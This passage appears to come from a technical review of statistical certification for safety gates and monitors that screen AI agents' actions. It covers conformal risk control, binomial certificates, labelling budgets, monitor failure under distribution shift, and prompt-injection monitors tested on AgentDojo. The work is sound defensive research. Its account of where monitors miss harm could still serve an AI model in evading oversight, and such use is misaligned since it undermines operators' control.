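*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that does not need exchangeability. The test used a medical question-answering model that kept learning during use. In 20 runs at each of three error budgets, from 20% to 30%, the running error rate among released answers never exceeded the budget. A harm gate would need a much tighter budget, and the method relies on a verifier that checks the answers.

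### Calibrating on whole runs

In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) calibrate on complete runs of an agent that retrieves documents and calls tools. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. Checking only the final answer can miss earlier failures, since a fluent answer may be based on the wrong document.

Their method combines the risk scores of the steps, S₁ to S_T, into a score for the run:

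run score = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

Five steps scored 10% each give a run score of 41%. CORA's formula then sets the threshold, using runs instead of actions.

When tools or documents change, the method gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones. It reports the remaining evidence as an effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 100 of 1,000 past runs have weight 9 and the rest have weight 1, the effective sample size is 1,800²/9,000 = 360.

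The guarantee under drift is only approximate. It adds a term for the distance between current runs and the weighted past runs, multiplied by how quickly failure rates change with that distance. Opoku and Banahene estimated a safety margin from this term and the effective sample size. In a test with deliberately worse retrieval and tools, the median margin was 67.5 percentage points, compared with a target of 8%. A margin that large is useful as a warning, but it rules out few possible failure rates.

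Their most realistic test used a pipeline that searched public text passages and could call a counting tool. After retrieval and tool use became harder, the reported "accepted-trajectory risk" was 5.5%, below the 8% target. It was 35.5% when only the final answer was calibrated. Like CORA's budget, this figure is a joint rate, the share of all tasks that were both accepted and failed. The method intervened on 86.4% of tasks and accepted only 13.6%, so about 40% of the accepted runs were failures (5.5/13.6).

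The loss is also zero whenever the system intervenes, even late in a run. That suits question answering, where withholding an answer does no damage, but an agent may have already sent an email by the time it is stopped. Yu and colleagues instead record the harm done before the stop and calibrate on that.

### Control on average and control with high probability

CORA's guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. In the example with 99 actions and a 5% budget, if the actions are independent and no scores tie, about 44% of possible calibration sets give a threshold whose true joint harm rate is above 5%, and about 9% give one whose rate is above 8%. The average stays within the budget because other sets give thresholds that are stricter than necessary.

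*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a stricter guarantee that keeps the risk within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. With 90% confidence and an exact binomial bound, the gate in the example could let through only one of the harmful calibration actions instead of four, and its threshold would drop from just below 0.74 to just below 0.35.

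They tested both versions on monitors that watch a language model's output as it appears and raise an alarm when a safety score falls too low. Both versions met their guaranteed limits on false alarms for mathematics problems and harmful conversations, and the average version caught more of the wrong answers on the mathematics problems. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of guarantee. With false alarms limited to about 30%, scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of another model's wrong answers, while scores based on that other model's own word probabilities caught about half.

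The same methods can limit missed detections by capping the gate's false negative rate. The operator calibrates only on harmful examples, so the cap can't be met just because harmful actions are rare. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* points out that this kind of guarantee still holds if attacks become more or less common, provided the attacks themselves stay the same. This approach causes more false alarms and requires enough harmful examples for calibration.

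### Capping false positives instead of harm

Harmless examples are much easier to collect. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use only these to limit how often a classifier acts on legitimate emails. For a new email with score s, they calculate

p = (1 + number of legitimate calibration emails scoring at least s) / (n + 1).

If 9 of 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as the one being checked, p is 10/2,001, or just under 0.5%. This means that at most about 0.5% of legitimate emails would look this suspicious, not that the email has a 0.5% chance of being legitimate. The system clears emails with p above 10%, blocks those at or below 0.5%, and sends the rest to analysts or specialists. An action gate could use the same tiers.

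The main experiment set a 1% limit on false positives. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores across the whole collection, so temperature scaling and isotonic regression led to the same decisions as the raw scores, and the false positive rate was 4.0% in all three cases. The conformal threshold reduced that rate to 0.8%, but the share of malicious or unwanted emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

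GPT-4o's scores were coarser still, and the share it caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three randomised runs gave finer scores and raised the share to 73.2%, still within the limit. Bista and colleagues advise rejecting a scorer if it misses too much under the false positive limit.

The limit on needless blocks assumes that legitimate emails stay similar, and it failed in some tests where they came from a different source. It doesn't depend on harmful emails, so it would still hold if attacks became more frequent or better disguised. A gate calibrated this way could therefore meet its limit while letting through a growing number of harmful actions.

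## How many labelled actions a certified gate needs when conditions change

CORA's formula keeps the joint harm rate within a budget on average. An operator can instead label a random sample of the actions that run and calculate an upper bound on their harm rate. When harm is rare, this takes so many labels that the bound may be out of date before the labelling is finished.

### What a clean sample proves

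Suppose an operator labels 2,995 accepted actions and finds none harmful. If the true harm rate among accepted actions were 0.1%, the chance of finding no harm would be 0.999^2995, or 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, finding no harm in n actions means the rate is below 3/n at the same confidence, so it takes about 300 actions to show that the rate is below 1% and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

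If the sample does contain harm, the operator can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound. This is the harm rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing that few or fewer harmful actions. One harmful action among the 2,995 raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and supporting the 0.1% limit would then take a sample of about 4,740 actions. The operator has to fix the sample size in advance, because labelling until the bound meets the limit gives a gate that exceeds it many chances to pass.

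A good gate can also fail. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 2,995 will contain at least one harmful action 78% of the time. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call the chance of passing the "availability" of a certificate. To calculate it, they find the largest number of errors that still passes, then the probability that a gate with a given true error rate makes no more errors than that. For a 0.1% limit, 95% confidence and at least an 80% chance of passing, the same method gives these approximate sample sizes:

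| True accepted harm rate | Labelled actions | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,995 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 4,740 | 1 |
| 0.05% | 19,400 | 12 |
| 0.09% | 600,000 | 560 |

### Why the margin costs more than the number of groups

Because an average can hide a dangerous kind of action, an operator may want a separate certificate for each kind. Priye and colleagues calculated how many accepted cases each group needs for an 80% chance of passing. They set the error limit at 10% and allowed a 5% chance that any certified group exceeds it:

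| Groups | True error rate | Labelled cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

With fifty groups, each test may wrongly pass a bad group only 0.1% of the time instead of 5%. The chance of a misleadingly good sample shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so the number of cases needed per group rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Fifty groups still need 22,500 cases in total.

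The margin between the true error rate and the limit has a larger effect on the number of labels needed. Random error in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so distinguishing 9% from 10% takes about 25 times as many cases as distinguishing 5% from 10%. The higher error rate also makes the counts slightly more variable, which raises the total increase to about thirtyfold. Fifty groups would then need about 670,000 cases. An operator who can't label that many could lower the gate's threshold until the true harm rate is well below the limit, but the gate would then block more harmless actions.

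Merging groups also saves labels, but choosing which ones to merge is hard. When Priye and colleagues used the true error rates to choose, the share of cases the gate could accept under a certificate rose by an average of 15.7 percentage points compared with making the groups similar in size. With rates estimated from a sample, the gain was only 0.5 points, partly because the grouping that scored best often did so by chance. Building the candidate groupings on one half of the planning data and choosing among them on the other half raised the gain to 6 points. A merged group's certificate covers only the group's average error rate, so if an operator merged payments with file edits, the error rate for payments could exceed the limit.

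The limit can also be too strict for the agent. In a test with 753 function calls, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent got 83% right. A gate could accept all the calls under a 30% error limit, 79% under a 20% limit and only 17% under a 10% limit. With a separate certificate for each of four tool categories, the share accepted under the 10% limit fell to 9%. An error here is any incorrect call, and many of these would do no harm.

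Operators should also plan for more than the minimum number of labels. At a 10% limit, one group can pass with 29 accepted cases and no errors. If an operator labels 58 cases before applying the gate, and the gate accepts half of all cases, an average of 29 labelled cases will be accepted, but about 45% of the time there will be fewer.

### Which labels can go into the sample

The binomial bound assumes that actions are independent draws from the same conditions and that their labels are accurate. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the 2,995 clean actions came from about 150 sessions of 20 actions each, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same session, they would carry about as much information as 1,030 independent actions. That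 would support a limit of about 0.3% instead of 0.1%. Labelling one random action from each session avoids most of the problem but requires far more sessions.

If reviewers miss a fifth of the harmful actions, a clean sample of 2,995 shows only that the true rate is below 0.125%. If they wrongly mark one harmless action in 1,000 as harmful, the sample will contain about three false reports of harm, and the gate would fail the test 95% of the time even if it never let harm through. A second review of each apparent harm would remove many false reports and take little work, because there are so few to check.

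Actions that testers invented to defeat the gate don't belong in the sample either, unless the operator weights them by how often such actions occur in normal work. Zhao distinguishes between testing that looks for faults and testing that estimates how often a system fails in use. An older study of nine IBM software products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

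### When no threshold passes

*What Can Be Enforced?* examines a certificate for the false negative rate. The certificate uses conformal risk control, as CORA does, but is calibrated only on harmful examples. With n harmful examples and a target rate of δ, a threshold can pass only if (n + 1)δ is at least 1. Otherwise the gate has to block every action. A target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 harmful examples, and a target of 1% needs at least 99.

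Harmful examples are hard to find. If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, an operator would have to label about 19,000 random proposals to collect 19 harmful ones. The operator can certify the accepted harm rate using mostly harmless actions, which are plentiful, but that certificate gives little information about how many harmful proposals the monitor detects.

The paper tested 23 language models as monitors on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were attackers' goals. Calibration used half of the data at a time, so it had only 17 or 18 attacks. At a 5% target for missed attacks, every monitor's gate blocked everything. At 10%, the threshold depended on the single lowest-scoring attack. At that target, one monitor, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of attacks, but the upper confidence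 bound was 26.4%, which is above the target.

Longer runs worsen the shortage if the operator divides the target among the steps. With a 5% target for a run of 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and the minimum rises from 19 harmful actions to 399. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, so 19 runs can be enough.

Even with enough labels, a gate may have no usable threshold if the actions it scores as low-risk still cause harm too often. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Restore*, studied an agent that repairs damaged photographs by choosing from 33 tools. Before using a tool, the agent estimates the probability that it will make the picture worse. In each of five calibration sets of 215 to 229 tool uses, they looked for a threshold that kept the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at or below 25%.

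One of the five sets had no eligible threshold, although in principle 11 low-scoring uses without any harm would have been enough to certify one. The other four sets gave thresholds of 0.46, 0.50, 0.59 and 0.66, so an operator with only one set could have got a much stricter or looser gate by chance. In a separate test of 2,147 tool uses, about 30% of those with the lowest scores were harmful, which is above the limit.

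Zhang and colleagues used these thresholds only as a diagnostic. Searching for any threshold that passes weakens the stated confidence, as other kinds of selection do. Priye and colleagues prevent this by fixing the order of the tests in advance. They test thresholds from strict to permissive, stop at the first failure and keep the last one that passed.

### Certificates after the traffic changes

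A certificate covers only the conditions in which the operator collected the labels. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when those conditions change, using a classifier that matches users' requests to one of 150 purposes. Some requests are out of scope, meaning none of the purposes fits. The target was 90% precision, meaning that at most 10% of accepted cases are errors.

| Change | Response | Precision | Cases accepted |
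|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old thresholds | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight by the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight by estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Outcome shift of 5% | Certify again with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Outcome shift of 10% | Certify again with new labels | – | None |

In the first three rows, only the base rates change, and each kind of request stays the same. Under the old thresholds, the error rate among accepted cases was almost 25%. Exact reweighting, which is related to the base-rate correction for toxicity scores, fixed this by randomly discarding in-scope examples until the calibration data matched the new mix. If only 6.25% of the original examples were out of scope, as in the main pool, about a fifth of the data would remain. The smaller sample and the harder mix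 both make a permissive threshold harder to certify. Estimating the new shares kept more cases but missed the target.

In the last two rows, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting can't help because the inputs are the same. With a 5% shift, new labels restored the target precision, but the gate accepted only about half of the cases. With a 10% shift, no threshold passed in any repetition, presumably because the new errors alone were enough to reach the error limit.

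Monitoring may not catch such a shift in time. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction that kept false alarms rare across all the tests. The monitor detected a 2.5% outcome shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Rare harm is even harder to track. Suppose a gate accepts 10,000 actions a day, the operator labels 500 of them, and the accepted harm rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%. On average, the operator would then find one harmful action every two days instead of one every four. A single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would need about 18,000 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Collecting those labels takes 36 days, during which the doubled rate causes about 180 extra harmful actions. User reports could reveal the problem sooner, especially if the damage is obvious.

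Changes in the mix of cases are easier to detect. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a list of options and abstain when a risk score is too high. One of its tests, which needs no labels, compares how often the model picked each option in its latest 50 choices with the usual frequencies. The test detected 95–99% of changes in how often each option was the correct answer, while detectors based on confidence or on the content of the input missed them.

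After an alarm, the system switches to the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and one on examples of shifted data. This limits the damage while the operator collects new labels, but it guarantees nothing under a new kind of shift. A better score made failures under shift less common but did not restore the guarantee. With a 10% error limit, the certified thresholds for a learned risk score exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests under shift, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 15 for thresholds certified in the same way on the model's own top probability.

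A gate can also update its evidence after every decision. *Conformal Selective Acting* tested this on medical questions reordered so that their difficulty changed over time. A method with a fixed certificate exceeded the 20% error limit in all ten runs of each shifted order, while the paper's method, which relies on a verifier to check each answer, never did.

### When to label again

Zhao recommends light monitoring between larger rounds of testing. Changes to the model, its instructions, its users or the way people judge failures each invalidate a different part of the old evidence. For an action gate, this suggests the following:

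| What changed | Use of the old labels | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor | Rescore the stored actions | Outcomes for actions that only the new gate accepts |
| The definition of harm | Review the stored actions again | None, if the records are detailed enough |
| The mix of familiar actions | Reweight them | Current shares, and labels for any new kind of action |
| The agent, its instructions or its retry limit | Compare with new results | A full sample from runs with the gate on |
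| The systems the agent works on | Keep those for unaffected systems | A full sample from the affected systems |

If the gate allows retries, a new monitor also requires new runs, because the stored records don't show how the agent would respond to different refusals.

How often an operator can certify a gate depends on the limit and how many actions the operator labels each day. If the true rate is half the limit, the operator who labels 500 actions a day needs about 39 days to certify a limit of 0.1%, but only about four days for 1%. If the monitor changes every two weeks, as the Sangfor chat guard did, the operator could never certify the 0.1% limit before the next version. The operator could label about three times as many actions, update the monitor less often, or certify each version at 1% and use a lower threshold for the most damaging kinds of action.

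Frequent certification also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A gate whose harm rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing each test. If an operator tests 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 51%. Dividing the 5% among all the tests planned for a year keeps that chance at or below 5%, and it increases the sample size no more than adding groups does. In the example with a 10% limit, planning for 50 tests instead of one would raise the sample for each test from 179 cases to 450.
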